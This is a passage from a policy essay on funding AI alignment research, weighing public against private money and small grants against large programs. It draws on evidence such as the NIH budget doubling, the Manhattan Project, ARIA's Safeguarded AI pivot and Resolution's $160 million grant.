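Panels can cause a different problem, because they usually reject a proposal that one expert loves and four dislike. According to AIP, a recent White House report on science policy recommends "golden tickets", which let a single technical reviewer put forward an unconventional proposal that a panel might reject. Part of the National Science Foundation is trying them out. They could suit theoretical alignment research, where few people can judge any given idea, but their value would depend heavily on which reviewers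 get them.

### Whether private money leaves less for governments to do

Coefficient Giving now expects to commit nearly 30 times as much in a year as the UK's Alignment Project has awarded in total. Public money can add to private money as well as overlap with it, so private funding on this scale does not necessarily make government funding redundant.

When the Alignment Project started in July 2025 with just over £15 million, the UK government invited other governments, philanthropists and companies to contribute. Their contributions made up much of the increase to £27 million. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* says that the company's money pays for more of the projects AISI has already vetted and doesn't affect how AISI chooses them. Donors could rely on AISI's reviews instead of hiring their own reviewers, and AISI could fund more of the proposals it liked.

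This arrangement could work on a much larger scale. Coefficient Giving's staff say that dozens of philanthropists hope to put tens of billions of dollars into AI safety and governance over the next several years, but that most of this money depends on a tiny number of advisers. A public panel could ask applicants for permission to share their proposals, then pass on the good ones it can't afford. The panel should check carefully what partners offer in return. Partners have pledged over $800 million to Genesis, which AIP notes may include contributions in kind. Google's share, for example, is $40 million in AI use and cloud credits, which can't pay a researcher's salary.

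A public grant can also replace a private one, and the shortage of grantmakers makes it harder for the private funder to redirect the money it saves. Suppose a government spends $100 million on alignment, and $60 million of it goes to groups that Coefficient Giving would otherwise have funded. If Coefficient Giving's grantmakers have no time to find other uses for the $60 million it saves, the field gains only $40 million that year.

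Private funders also compete with governments for the people who judge projects. Resolution, which started with $160 million from Coefficient Giving, hired several of AISI's alignment researchers. They may achieve more there than they did in government, and Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* describes plans for a small budget to fund work elsewhere, so some of their judgment will still help outside groups. But AISI has to replace them, and Resolution says a shortage of experienced researchers to found new organizations is one of the things delaying the use of funds.

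Governments still have plenty to fund. Coefficient Giving expects to keep turning down many proposals, including good ones, because it wants to concentrate on its most important bets. It also has little reason to have a grantmaker spend a week on a £100,000 project in a university department it has never dealt with. A ministry that hired ten reviewers and opened a call to such departments would probably add more research than one that gave the same money to groups Coefficient Giving already supports, even if those groups are better on average.

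## What happened when governments expanded other sciences quickly

No government has yet expanded alignment research quickly, so the best evidence on how well it would go comes from other sciences. The best-studied case is the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest funder of biomedical research. Its budget nearly doubled in five years and then stopped growing.

### The doubling of the NIH budget

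Congress raised the NIH's yearly budget from about $14 billion in 1998 to $27 billion in 2003. Freeman and Van Reenen (2009), in *What If Congress Doubled R&D Spending on the Physical Sciences?*, studied the episode because politicians wanted to do something similar for physics. They put the increase at 66%, or about 11% a year, after adjusting for the rising price of biomedical research. The budget then rose by 3% in 2004 and 2.2% in 2005 and stayed flat for two years, so by 2007 inflation had cut its value by 10.9%.

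In 2007 the NIH could still buy nearly 50% more research than in 1998. Yet a scientist at one of its institutes called the period "a completely new category of nightmare". The table shows why, using figures for the NIH's main grants to individual scientists, which pay for a laboratory head and a small team.

| | 1998 | 2003 | 2006 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applications from first-time applicants | 6,817 | 8,377 | 9,399 |
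| Awards to them | 1,545 | 1,720 | 1,384 |
| Success rate | 22.7% | 20.5% | 14.7% |
| Applications from previously funded scientists | 13,666 | 16,325 | 19,822 |
| Awards to them | 4,782 | 5,730 | 4,677 |
| Success rate | 35.0% | 35.1% | 23.6% |

During the doubling, the number of these awards rose by only 18%. The average award for a new project grew by about 59%, from about $217,000 in 1997 to $345,000 in 2003, not adjusted for inflation. So much of the money made existing kinds of grant bigger, and the chance of getting one barely changed.

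After 2003, awards fell by 19% while applications rose by 18%. Most of the extra applications came from a rise in the number of applicants, which grew by 15% in three years, while applications per person hardly changed. Some of these people had presumably trained or found jobs during the boom and needed their own grants just as it ended. Reviewers also became harder to satisfy. Of the new projects that won funding in 2003, 51% did so with their first application, compared with 28% in 2007. Having to revise an application could delay a project by about a year.

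Laboratory heads had used much of the new money to hire postdocs, scientists in temporary posts after their doctorates. About three-quarters of postdocs in the 1970s went on to academic jobs, but by the 2000s only 20% to 30% could expect to.

In *Rescuing US biomedical research from its systemic flaws*, Alberts, Kirschner and colleagues (2014) blame the field's problems on a long-standing assumption that its budget would always grow. Trainees do most of the work in American biomedical laboratories, so successful scientists train far more people than are needed to replace them. Universities also had reasons to expand, because grants could cover professors' salaries and help pay the debt on new buildings. By 2014 the NIH's budget was at least 25% smaller than in 2003 after inflation, and the share of applications it funded had fallen from around 30% to the low teens. Alberts and colleagues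 say that applicants and reviewers responded by avoiding risky ideas.

This is an opinion piece, but its four writers had little reason to disparage the NIH. One of them, Harold Varmus, was its director when the doubling began, and all four "strongly believe" that more funding would do good. They complain that the system "has no built-in regulator", so it quickly absorbs any increase and then needs a larger one.

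The doubling didn't cause all of this. The average age at which scientists got their first major NIH grant rose from 35.2 in 1970 to 42.9 in 2005, but Freeman and Van Reenen treat the rise as an older trend that the NIH failed to use its new money to reverse. Success rates had also been falling for a long time. *What's Wrong with NIH Grants?*, Statecraft's interview with the former head of the agency's outside grants, puts the rate at 60% at one time and about 10% now. We can't observe what would have happened if the NIH had grown steadily instead, so it's hard to say how much worse the surge made things.

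The extra science is just as hard to find. American laboratories' output of biomedical papers grew steadily after 1999, with no obvious jump. Freeman and Van Reenen also cite a comparison of scientists who narrowly won an NIH grant with scientists who narrowly missed one. Winning had only a small effect on how much they published, though the effect was larger for younger scientists. Those who missed out may have found money elsewhere. Paper counts are also a crude measure, since the doubling could have improved the quality of research without increasing the number of papers.

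The alignment field already trains many more people than it can employ, so a government that paid for thousands of additional fellowships and then froze its budget would repeat the NIH's mistake. An alignment researcher who loses a grant can usually find a well-paid job in machine learning, while a 40-year-old cell biologist has fewer options. That is better for the researcher, but the field would lose people faster.

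The NIH's budget grew less rapidly than the word "doubling" suggests. Alignment's technical staff has grown by about 21% a year since 2010, nearly twice the NIH's real growth rate during its boom. The NIH case is therefore weak evidence that 20% a year is too fast, but much better evidence that even moderate growth does harm if people plan for it to continue and it doesn't.

### How much of the money went into pay

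In *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, Goolsbee (1998) tried to measure how much of an increase in research funding goes to higher pay for scientists instead of more research. He compared federal research spending with wages in the Current Population Survey, a US government survey of household jobs and earnings.

Forbes ASAP's *Rerouting the Pork Barrel* (1999) reports that the data ran from 1968 to 1994, when most federal research money went to the Pentagon. If that money was pushing up pay, people with defense skills should have gained most. Aeronautical, mechanical, metallurgical and electrical engineers gained, while mining, civil, industrial and chemical engineers, who did little defense work, did not. This makes it less likely that pay rose for a reason that affected all engineers.

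Goolsbee concluded that the usual estimates of how much research government money buys may be 30% to 50% too high. On this reading, higher pay absorbed about a quarter of the added spending if the estimates are 30% too high, and a third if they are 50% too high. Forbes ASAP reported that most of the money had gone into salaries, a stronger claim than his figures support.

I would expect his method to overstate the effect somewhat.

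A military build-up increases purchases of aircraft and radar as well as research, and those purchases also create work for aeronautical and electrical engineers. Average pay can also rise because the people in a job have become more experienced. Goolsbee accepted that higher pay eventually draws more students into science, a benefit that a comparison of wages alone leaves out.

Similarly, the later paper *The effectiveness of subsidies revisited* finds that in a group of rich countries, subsidies to companies raise research spending by 20% to 30% more than they raise research employment. In the labor-supply formula, that corresponds to an elasticity of roughly 3 to 5. Goolsbee's range corresponds to 2 or 3, although he calls supply "quite inelastic". If these numbers held for alignment, most of an increase in the wage bill would pay for additional people.

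Waiting doesn't necessarily bring pay back down. *Do R&D tax incentives lead to higher wages for R&D workers?* (Lokshin and Mohnen, 2012) studied Dutch companies that got tax relief on their researchers' wages between 1997 and 2004. When the share of the wage covered by the relief rose by a tenth, say from 20% to 22%, wages rose by 2% in the short run and 2.4% in the long run. Employees may be able to bargain for part of a subsidy even when there are many other candidates.

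The Pentagon was a huge employer of aeronautical engineers, but a public alignment program would be too small to affect what machine learning engineers earn. It could raise the pay of senior alignment researchers, because there are few of them. Nonprofits without public money would then have to match those salaries, much as Goolsbee argued that defense research raised costs for computer makers. A ministry could watch for this by asking the groups it funds to report each year what they pay for the same few jobs. If those salaries rise quickly while the number of staff doesn't, the budget has probably grown too fast.

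### Paying scientists to change direction

Recruiting scientists from other fields would avoid some of the wait for new ones to train, but only if established scientists are willing to change subjects. *The Elasticity of Science* (Myers 2020) uses NIH records to estimate how much money it takes to get them to switch.

The NIH sometimes sets aside $2 million to $3 million for a narrow topic, such as brain tumors in children, and invites proposals. Myers looked at who applied, how close their earlier papers were to the topic, and how much money was on offer. A scientist whose work is close to the topic gives up little by applying, while one whose work is further away has to learn new methods and perhaps abandon a promising project. Myers compared the scientists who applied with those who didn't to infer how much extra money it took to offset a given distance from the topic.

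Getting scientists to change what they worked on took a lot of money. According to Myers's own summary in *Scientist led or mission oriented* (2019), a scientist would have to expect about $4 million to shift their work by 30%. Shifts of that size are common in the data, but $4 million is more than any of the NIH's usual grants provide. An early draft, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), said that a change Myers described as small would take a fourfold increase in funds, or an extra $1 million a year.

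He also tested whether the money changed what the winners did. The NIH can fund one proposal and reject another of equal quality because the first happens to compete for a larger budget, so he compared scientists in that position. The funded scientists published more than the unfunded ones, and their papers were closer to the requested topic. Both effects disappeared after four to five years.

Recruiting 20 outside researchers a year, as in the earlier growth model, would take $80 million in grants at $4 million each. The grants would pay for their research as well as persuade them to switch fields. The published version of Myers's paper suggests that targeted research may more than make up for its extra cost because it attracts more productive scientists. The 2018 draft had found costs and benefits about equal.

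Alignment could be cheaper to move into than a new branch of biology, which may require different animals, equipment and tissue samples. A cryptographer moving into alignment needs mostly time and a well-posed question. Funders can also start with scientists who are already curious about alignment, who will probably accept much less money than the average scientist would.

The fading is harder to avoid. A professor whose three-year alignment grant isn't renewed will probably return to their old subject, and so will their students. Myers points out that hardly any major funder pays scientists just to change their laboratory's focus, without expecting papers right away. An alignment funder could offer a year of such support, then five years of ordinary funding to those who turn out to be good at alignment research.

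### Whether the last dollar still paid

*Public R&D Investments and Private-Sector Patenting* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues, 2019) provides the strongest evidence that the NIH had not run out of good projects, despite the disappointing paper counts from the doubling of its budget.

At the NIH, panels organized by scientific subject score the applications, but institutes organized by disease pay for them, according to Myers's online appendix to *The Elasticity of Science*. Suppose a panel on bacteria gives two proposals similar scores, but one goes to an institute with money left and the other goes to an institute that has just run out. The first proposal's area of research gets a windfall that has little to do with its promise. Azoulay and colleagues traced the papers that came out of such windfalls to the company patents that built on them. An extra $10 million in NIH funding led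 to about 2.7 more patents.

This is close to a marginal return, because it compares areas that got a little more money with similar areas that got a little less. The NIH was already spending billions of dollars a year, and the next $10 million still bought something that companies could use, so additional projects can still be worthwhile when a budget is large.

But each windfall was small compared with the NIH budget, and it went to laboratories that had already written a good proposal and had people to carry it out. The estimate is therefore weak evidence of what happens when every area gets much more money at once and they all try to hire the same postdocs. This difference may be why the estimate looks better than the record of the doubling. Alignment research also has no equivalent of patents, which companies have a commercial reason to file, so its funders would find it harder to learn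 whether their last dollar was doing any good.

The returns to research also arrive late. Conversable Economist's *How Much Does Federal R&D Pay Off?* (2026) reviews estimates of what would happen if the US government spent another $30 billion a year on research, about 0.1% of GDP, for ten years. After about a decade, GDP per person would be about 0.1% higher, and the benefits would continue after the spending stopped. That is a good investment for a country that can wait thirty years, but alignment research that takes ten years to produce results may come after companies have built the systems it was meant to make safe.

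### Wartime research

The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, absorbed money far faster than the NIH. A 2009 Congressional Research Service report by Deborah Stine puts its spending at about $16 million in 1942, $344 million in 1943, $939 million in 1944, $610 million in 1945 and $281 million in 1946. Around 125,000 people worked on it at its peak in the summer of 1944.

Research was a small part of the Manhattan Project's cost. The Brookings Institution's *Atomic Audit* (1998) breaks down about $1.9 billion of the spending. The laboratory at Los Alamos, where physicists designed the bombs, cost $74 million, and other research and development cost about $70 million, together under 8% of the total. Most of the rest went to building and running the plants in Tennessee and Washington State that made uranium and plutonium, and most of the project's 125,000 people were construction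 and plant workers. An alignment program could spend as quickly only if it had something comparable to build.

Official inaction, rather than a lack of money, held up the atomic bomb project at the start. Einstein warned Roosevelt about atomic weapons in a letter dated August 1939. *Industrializing a small field* recounts that British scientists later worked out that a bomb would need a few kilograms of uranium instead of tons, and sent their report to the head of the American uranium committee, who locked it in his safe. The physicist Mark Oliphant had to fly to the United States to press the point in person. Spending rose sharply only after Vannevar Bush, whose recruits included the presidents of MIT and Harvard, took charge of wartime research.

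By then, the country had plenty of trained physicists, including refugees from Europe. The war had interrupted their ordinary work, and universities lent them out. The military could also send young scientists to the laboratories instead of the front, which no peacetime ministry can do.

The Manhattan Project also had a clear test of success. In December 1942, physicists in Chicago showed that a nuclear reaction could sustain itself, and anyone who understood the instruments could see that it did. In July 1945, a test bomb exploded in New Mexico. Because the goals were clear, leaders could fund several ways of making bomb material at the same time and judge each by how much it produced. They could risk money on a method that might fail because they would find out if it did.

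Alignment resembles the Manhattan Project more in its supply of trained people than in having a decisive test. Machine learning engineers, cryptographers and statisticians already know much of what they would need for alignment research, but AI companies are competing for many of them, whereas in 1942 the companies were working for the government. A central program could set targets for measurable work, such as reducing cheating on coding tasks, but nobody can run an equivalent of the Chicago experiment for methods meant to control much stronger models. Central authority is also less useful for developing those methods, because a director who can't tell which approach is working may just close the wrong ones sooner.

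When the war ended, spending fell by more than two-thirds from its peak within two years. The drop was far steeper than the NIH's, but it didn't wreck American physics. Many of the scientists had university jobs to return to, and demand for physicists was growing. The NIH's postdocs had been hired for the boom and had no permanent jobs to fall back on.

### How fast to grow, and what happens afterwards

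Freeman and Van Reenen explain the NIH's trouble with a simple model. If K is the number of researchers, I the number who join in a year and δ the share who leave, then

K(t) = I(t) + (1 − δ) × K(t−1).

A growing field needs newcomers to fill new jobs as well as to replace the people who leave. When growth stops, it needs only the replacements. Another assumption is that disruption rises faster than the size of the change, so that opening five laboratories at once is more than five times as disruptive as opening one. In the simplest version, disruption rises with the square of the number of researchers added each year.

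The table applies this to alignment. It starts with 600 researchers, 10% of whom leave each year, and doubles the total over different periods by adding the same number each year. The last column shows how many extra years of work researchers do in the first ten years.

| Time taken to double | Newcomers in the last year of growth | Newcomers the year after | Total disruption (one year = 100) | Extra researcher-years |
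|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 660 | 120 | 100 | 6,000 |
| 2 years | 390 | 120 | 50 | 5,700 |
| 5 years | 228 | 120 | 20 | 4,800 |
| 10 years | 174 | 120 | 10 | 3,300 |

Spreading the growth over five years instead of one avoids 80% of the disruption and gives up 20% of the extra research. Spreading it over ten years avoids little more disruption and gives up another 25% of the research. Nobody has measured disruption in this field, and using the square is only a convenient assumption, but two to five years looks sensible unless hiring is very disruptive. Freeman and Van Reenen prefer slow growth because they are considering the long run. A government that expects dangerous AI systems within a few years should give more weight to the last column and accept more disruption.

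Even in the five-year case, the number of newcomers falls by nearly half as soon as growth stops. Training programs would have expanded to supply 228 people a year, but there would be jobs for only 120.

Grants have a similar problem. Suppose a fund makes four-year grants, pays for them one year at a time, and doubles its budget from $100 million to $200 million over five years. Each year, the money for new grants is the budget increase plus what expiring grants free up. In the last year of growth, that is about $66 million. A year later, with the budget still at $200 million, it is $42 million, so applicants would have over a third less money to compete for.

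The fund could avoid this by setting aside the full cost of each grant when it makes the award. That would also protect groups from late payments. *Science, Interrupted* studies NIH laboratories whose grant renewals were delayed. In the two years around the delay, they cut spending by over 20% in an average month and by over 90% at the lowest point, mostly by paying staff less. Laboratories with other grants coped better, but many alignment nonprofits depend heavily on one or two funders.

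Freeman and Van Reenen suggest adding a little to every grant, which universities would save and use as bridge funding when budgets level off. If an alignment program with a $50 million budget put aside 10% a year for five years, it would have $25 million, enough to keep half of its work going for a year. Alberts and colleagues propose that the government publish a five-year spending plan and update it annually. The plan wouldn't bind Congress, but it would give universities some warning. They also want laboratories to employ more permanent staff scientists and fewer trainees. And they want the government to pay for students through fellowships instead of research grants, so that it can control the number of students.

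Private funding makes these precautions more urgent. Many of the large grants that Coefficient Giving made in 2026 last two or three years, so recipients will seek renewals in 2028 and 2029. If philanthropy has stopped growing by then, alignment could face a funding squeeze like the one in 2004. New US public money could start to arrive at about the same time. A steady public budget that can keep the best of these groups going would do more good than another surge that competes with philanthropists for the same people now and ends when those people need it most.

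## Many small grants or a few large programs

A government with a steady budget still has to decide how to divide it. With $100 million, it could make 200 grants of $500,000 or fund four directed programs of $25 million each. If a researcher costs $300,000 a year, including computing and overheads, a small grant pays for one researcher for about 20 months, and a large program pays for about 28 researchers for three years.

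Small grants make sense mainly because nobody knows which approach to alignment will work. Two hundred projects can try many ideas, including some that a program director would think silly, and one person's bad judgment can't ruin them all. An economist or a cryptographer can also use a small grant to try alignment before committing to it. *Concentration or dispersal of research funding?* (Aagaard, Kladakis and Nielsen, 2019) collects further arguments, including the biologist Bruce Alberts's 1985 warning that the heads of big laboratories turn into "science managers" with little time for research. Large units also tend to perpetuate themselves, which makes it harder for a funder to change its priorities.

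Supporters of large programs can reply that some work can't be split into 20-month projects. A team building a system to monitor AI agents needs engineers, security specialists and people who train models, all working on the same code and talking every day. The head of a large program can also stop a failing line of work and move its staff to a better one, while 200 separate grantees will mostly continue the work they promised.

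Two hundred small grants need 200 senior researchers who can run a project without close supervision, while four large programs might need only 20 to supervise everyone else. Alignment research may not have 200 such people to spare, so a government that chose small grants would depend heavily on established scientists from other fields.

### Dividing $100 million

Suppose that each small grant has a 2% chance of producing a major result, and that projects succeed or fail independently. The chance of at least one major result from 200 grants is then 1 − 0.98²⁰⁰, or about 98%. To match that, four large programs would each need about a 64% chance of success, which few research directors would promise, since 1 − (1 − 0.64)⁴ is also about 98%.

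But if each small project has only a 0.1% chance of producing a major result, the 200 together have an 18% chance of producing at least one. The large programs together would match that if each had only about a 5% chance.

| Chance of success for one small grant | Chance of at least one success in 200 | Chance each of four large programs needs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 18% | 5% |
| 0.5% | 63% | 22% |
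| 1% | 87% | 39% |
| 2% | 98% | 64% |

In every row, a large program has to do as well as the 50 small grants that the same money would buy. That is hard if the problem is a theorem that one mathematician might prove, but easy if the problem is to build and test a monitoring system, which one person has almost no chance of finishing in 20 months.

The assumption that projects are independent favors small grants. Suppose all 200 depend on the premise that methods tested on today's models will also work on much stronger ones, and that premise has a 50% chance of being false. Every project fails if the premise is false, and each has a 4% chance of success if it's true, so the average chance is still 2%. But the chance of at least one success falls from 98% to about 50%. Four programs based on unrelated premises would each need only a 16% chance of success to match that. A funder that wants to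 diversify should therefore count the different ideas it is funding, which may be far fewer than its grants.

The funder also has to recognize which projects succeeded. If each of 200 projects has a 2% chance of producing a major result, four will do so on average. If reviewers mistake 5% of the other 196 for major results, the funder will see about 14 apparent successes, of which about ten are false. It could identify the real ones by paying other groups to repeat the work, but only if it has reserved some money.

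### Grant size and research output

The choice therefore depends on how quickly results improve as a project gets more money. Fortin and Currie (2013), in *Big Science vs. Little Science*, tried to measure this for 374 university researchers in Canada who won grants from the country's main science council in 2002. They compared each person's funding over four years with the number of papers the person published and how often other scientists cited them. Their model was

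I = a × F^b,

where I is a researcher's scientific impact, F is the funding, and a and b are constants. If b is 1, twice the money produces twice the impact. If b is below 1, two small grants produce more than one grant of twice the size.

For the number of papers, b was about 0.4 for animal biologists and ecologists and 0.84 for chemists. At 0.4, doubling one researcher's grant produces 32% more papers, while giving the same grant to a second researcher produces 100% more. For total citations, b ranged from 0.73 to 1.14, and Fortin and Currie could not rule out a value of 1 in any of the three subjects. Leaving out the smallest grants raised the biologists' figure for papers from 0.40 to 0.98, so part of the apparent advantage of small grants came from researchers with very little funding.

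A researcher with twice the average funding could expect their most cited paper to get 58% more citations than an average grantee's. But researchers varied so much that the best paper from one well-funded researcher got 14% fewer citations, on average, than the best paper from a random pair who each had half as much money. Fortin and Currie recommend treating each grantee as an experiment and funding more of them.

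Following this advice cost little in Canada, because the grants paid for students, supplies and fieldwork while universities paid the professors. By contrast, an alignment funder that adds a second researcher at a nonprofit usually has to pay a full salary.

The NIH makes larger grants, and its staff have studied what they produce. *The NIH must reduce disparities in funding to maximize its return* (Wahls, 2018) describes two of these analyses. In one, a scientist's first standard grant, worth $200,000 a year before overheads, led to about five papers, while a third grant of the same size added about one. In the other, *Marginal Returns and Levels of Research Grant Support among Scientists* by Lauer, Roychowdhury and colleagues, the return on an extra dollar peaked when a scientist had about $400,000 a year, including overheads. At half or twice that amount, the return was 25% to 40% as high.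 Some laboratories therefore seemed to have too little money and others too much, and Wahls proposed a minimum of $200,000 and a maximum of $800,000.

In May 2017, the NIH announced a limit equivalent to three standard grants per scientist. It dropped the plan a month later.

*The Rule of 21, Part 2*, a Calling Bullshit case study by the biologist Carl Bergstrom, explains why the NIH's reasoning was unsound. The agency had compared scientists who had different amounts of money. If reviewers are any good, better scientists get more money, so the comparison doesn't show what would happen if the NIH moved money between them.

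Suppose three laboratories receive $100,000, $200,000 and $400,000 and publish one, four and nine papers. Between the first and the second, an extra $100,000 seems to buy three papers. Between the second and the third, each extra $100,000 seems to buy 2.5. The return appears to diminish, so the NIH might take $100,000 from the largest laboratory and give it to the smallest. But if each laboratory's output is proportional to its money, the largest would lose 2.25 papers and the smallest would gain one.

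Fortin and Currie also followed the same researchers over time, which avoids confusing the effect of money with differences in ability. Researchers whose grants increased did not become more productive on average, though four years may be too short to see the full effect.

Aagaard and colleagues reviewed 92 publications, including 19 studies of grant size and performance. Seventeen of the 19 found no benefit from larger grants, a negative effect, or a benefit that leveled off or shrank beyond some size. That size varied a lot. In one NIH institute, output fell once a laboratory had more than about $750,000, while in another, returns began to diminish only when a single grant passed about $4.5 million. Most of this research concerns North America, and nearly half of the publications cover medicine.

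Very small groups also did badly. Bloch, Schneider and Sinkjær (2016) report in *Size, Accumulation and Performance for Research Grants* that research groups seem to need about five to eight members, with no conclusive evidence that growing further makes them more efficient. At $300,000 a person, such a group costs $1.5 million to $2.4 million a year. If alignment is similar, many of the best grants would be several times larger than the small ones in the example but far smaller than the $25 million programs.

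Few of these studies covered anything like a directed program. The closest are two studies of "centers of excellence", which get large grants to build up one strong group. In Japan, the centers published more in four of eight fields. In Scandinavia, well-known groups gained less from becoming centers than less recognized groups did. *Scientific Productivity*, a statement by NIGMS, the NIH institute for basic medical science, says that large budgets don't give the best return in basic research, but that some applied work, such as clinical trials, can need large teams. Some alignment research is closer to a clinical trial than to basic biology, so it may need large teams too.

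### Whether small teams have newer ideas

Small groups might also do a different kind of research. Wu, Wang and Evans (2017), in *Large Teams Have Developed Science and Technology; Small Teams Have Disrupted It*, later published in *Nature*, analyzed more than 50 million papers, patents and software projects. They wanted to know whether later researchers treated a paper as a replacement for earlier work or as an addition to it. Their measure was

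D = (N₁ − N₂) / (N₁ + N₂ + N₃),

where N₁ is the number of later papers that cite the new paper but none of its references, N₂ the number that cite both, and N₃ the number that cite only the references. A paper scores close to 1 if people cite it and forget what it was based on, and close to −1 if they nearly always cite it together with its predecessors.

Larger teams scored lower on disruption. Solo authors were as likely as five-person teams to write one of the most cited papers, but 72% more likely to write one of the most disruptive. About two-thirds of the effect of team size remained when Wu and colleagues compared papers by the same scientist and controlled for subject.

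Two details make this less useful for an alignment funder. The pattern did not hold consistently in computing, where researchers publish mainly at conferences, which the data did not cover. Small teams funded by leading government agencies were also no more disruptive than large ones. Wu and colleagues suggest this may be because reviewers prefer safe proposals, applicants write what such reviewers want, or the proposal commits a team to a plan it would otherwise have abandoned. A government that makes small grants but holds recipients to detailed milestones could lose the main advantage of small teams.

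Huang and Xie argued in *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive* (October 2026) that the finding comes largely from how Wu and colleagues measured disruption. Large teams cite more references, so a later paper that cites their work is more likely to cite one of those references too, which lowers D. When Huang and Xie randomly deleted references from larger teams' papers until the lists were as short as those of single authors, the trend reversed. They then proposed a new measure, which calculates D separately for each reference and averages the results. It rose from 0.19 for single authors to 0.25 for teams of ten or more. It was also much better at identifying prize-winning papers. On computer science papers that had won "test of time" awards, the old measure was barely better than chance.

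Lin, Yang and Wu (2026) replied the same month in *Large Teams Consistently Develop Science*, showing that the new measure gives too much weight to obscure references. If 1,000 papers cite a new paper and only 100 cite one of its references, the score for that reference can't fall below (900 − 100)/1,000 = 0.8, even if all 100 cite both. Most reference lists contain many little-cited works, so nearly every famous paper looks disruptive. Of 107 Nobel Prize papers that the old measure classes as building on earlier work, the new one classes 106 as disruptive.

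Lin and colleagues also compared papers with reference lists of the same length, and larger teams were still more likely to write papers that built strongly on earlier work. But that comparison covered only the lowest-scoring 5% of papers, so it doesn't show that small teams write more of the most disruptive ones. A funder shouldn't choose between small and large grants based on a dispute this unsettled. The number of authors on a paper is also a poor measure of a program's size, since a 50-person laboratory can publish papers by teams of three.

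### Why citations are a poor guide for alignment

Nearly all of this evidence relies on citations, which show what other researchers read and build on. In alignment, the work that researchers build on can differ greatly from the work that makes AI systems safer. Papers on training models from human preferences have thousands of citations, in large part because the method made chatbots better products. An engineer at an AI company may use an alignment method to train a new model and never publish anything about it, so the researchers who invented the method get no citation for perhaps the most useful result their work could have.

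Citations also take years to accumulate, and in a field that has trouble recognizing good work, they may mostly reflect what is fashionable. Counting new topics instead helps a little, though a topic can become popular without being useful. *The effectiveness of Japanese public funding to generate emerging topics* found that researchers with larger grants started more new topics in medicine and biology, but the smallest grants produced the most new topics for the money.

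An alignment funder could ask whether a second group got the same result, whether a method found faults deliberately planted in a model, and whether any developer now uses the method. If the funder recorded the answers and the amount for every grant, within a few years it would have better evidence than studies of Canadian ecologists can provide.

### Resolution's $160 million

Resolution, Geoffrey Irving's new nonprofit, is the clearest example of a large bet on alignment. Pirate Wires (2026) reports that the nonprofit was founded in June 2026 and announced its grant from Coefficient Giving in July. Coefficient Giving confirmed the grant six weeks after the first conversation.

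Resolution will receive a base of $108 million and up to $52 million more, depending on how well its hiring goes and how much computing it needs. It plans to put researchers from several related areas in close contact, with money for AI systems that help with proofs and for small and medium-sized experiments. It will pay well above the norm for nonprofits and universities, though it won't match the shares that AI companies offer. Its leaders argue that many good groups already do rigorous research, but at an academic pace, while AI developers move fast because they have more resources and quicker feedback.

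The conditions protect Coefficient Giving from paying for posts that Resolution can't fill, which is sensible when senior researchers are scarce. But they are based on Resolution's spending, so Resolution could meet them all without producing a useful result. A government that copied this arrangement could make the last third of the money depend on research results as well. For example, it could ask an outside panel after two years whether the group had settled any of its original questions. Showing that an approach doesn't work would count.

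Resolution's leaders can divide one large grant among several approaches and drop some of them, so the grant is not necessarily a single bet. But the same few people choose all the approaches, so their shared blind spots affect everything Resolution does. If Irving is wrong about how useful theory will be, much of the $160 million will go to work that other funders would have rejected.

### How ARIA changed course

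The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is a UK government funder that gives program directors large budgets and considerable freedom. Its Safeguarded AI program has £59 million, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025). The program aims to give numerical guarantees about how safely an AI system will behave. One part develops mathematical tools for this, and nine teams work on methods for providing the guarantees in practice. Another part was going to build specialized AI systems that used the tools.

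ARIA planned to have a single organization build those systems. It first paid a handful of teams to write full proposals. ARIA (2025) then invited bids for one £18 million grant, with bids due by 1 October 2025. Bidders had to show technical ability and strong governance to keep their decisions in line with the program's mission.

ARIA never made the grant. On 28 November 2025, ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) announced that general AI systems had improved so quickly that extending the tools would do more good than building specialized systems to use them. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* now lists that part of the program as canceled. Nora Ammann has since replaced David Dalrymple as director and published a new version of the plan. ARIA intends to turn the tools into open infrastructure, and the first applications will probably be in cybersecurity and microelectronics.

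ARIA dropped a plan worth nearly a third of the program's budget within two months of the deadline, before it had committed the £18 million. Supporters say a directed program can do this. If ARIA had already divided the money into 36 grants of £500,000, most recipients would probably have carried on to the end.

But outsiders can't tell whether ARIA was right, because nobody will see what the £18 million would have produced. The bidders also spent months on proposals that came to nothing, and some may hesitate before bidding for public money again. The new applications could also take the program further from alignment. A proof that a chip design has no errors is useful, but it doesn't show that a language model will do what its users intend. A government that pays for a directed program should therefore expect the program to change after it is approved.

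### Focused research organizations

A focused research organization is a nonprofit with one technical goal, a full-time team and a planned end date, usually about five years away. It typically costs tens of millions of dollars. It aims to build something that many scientists need but that takes too much engineering for a university laboratory and isn't profitable enough for a company. The US nonprofit Convergent Research has helped start several. One develops Lean, a programming language in which computers can check mathematical proofs, and another is working on cheaper ways to map the wiring of brains.

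An alignment version could build a large public collection of AI models with hidden faults, so that any group could test its auditing tools on them. A team of 25 at $300,000 per person per year would cost $37.5 million over five years. Its leaders would know what they were trying to make, and the funder could check each year how many models were finished and whether outside groups used them.

This makes such an organization a relatively safe way for a government to spend a large sum, since the government can specify the product in advance. It suits problems where researchers agree on what they need, but not questions like what it would mean for a model to have a goal. The planned end date stops the organization from outlasting its usefulness, but somebody has to maintain the product afterwards. The collection of faulty models would soon be out of date unless another group kept adding newer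 ones, so the government should arrange for that upkeep before signing the first contract.

### Matching the design to the problem

For measurable experiments, the evidence favors groups of about five to eight people with enough computing to run their own tests. These groups are large enough to combine different skills, and $100 million could fund roughly 40 to 65 of them for a year. Large programs are worth adding where the parts of a solution have to work together, as in a monitoring system that must withstand attacks from the model it monitors.

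Theory suits small grants better. Mathematicians don't need many colleagues to prove a theorem, and they are spread over hundreds of universities. They do need someone who can tell them whether their assumptions make sense for real models, but a small grant can come with that help. The UK's Alignment Project made grants of £50,000 to £1 million, and UK AISI says recipients could also get computing and regular advice from an alignment researcher. Resolution is betting that theorists now gain more from working together because AI systems can do part of the work. If that is right, the balance of theory funding would shift towards larger groups.

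Conceptual research needs small grants for a different reason. A program's director usually can't tell which lines of work to drop. Long grants to a few people who disagree with each other would protect against one director's mistaken theory better than a program would.

### Moving money as results arrive

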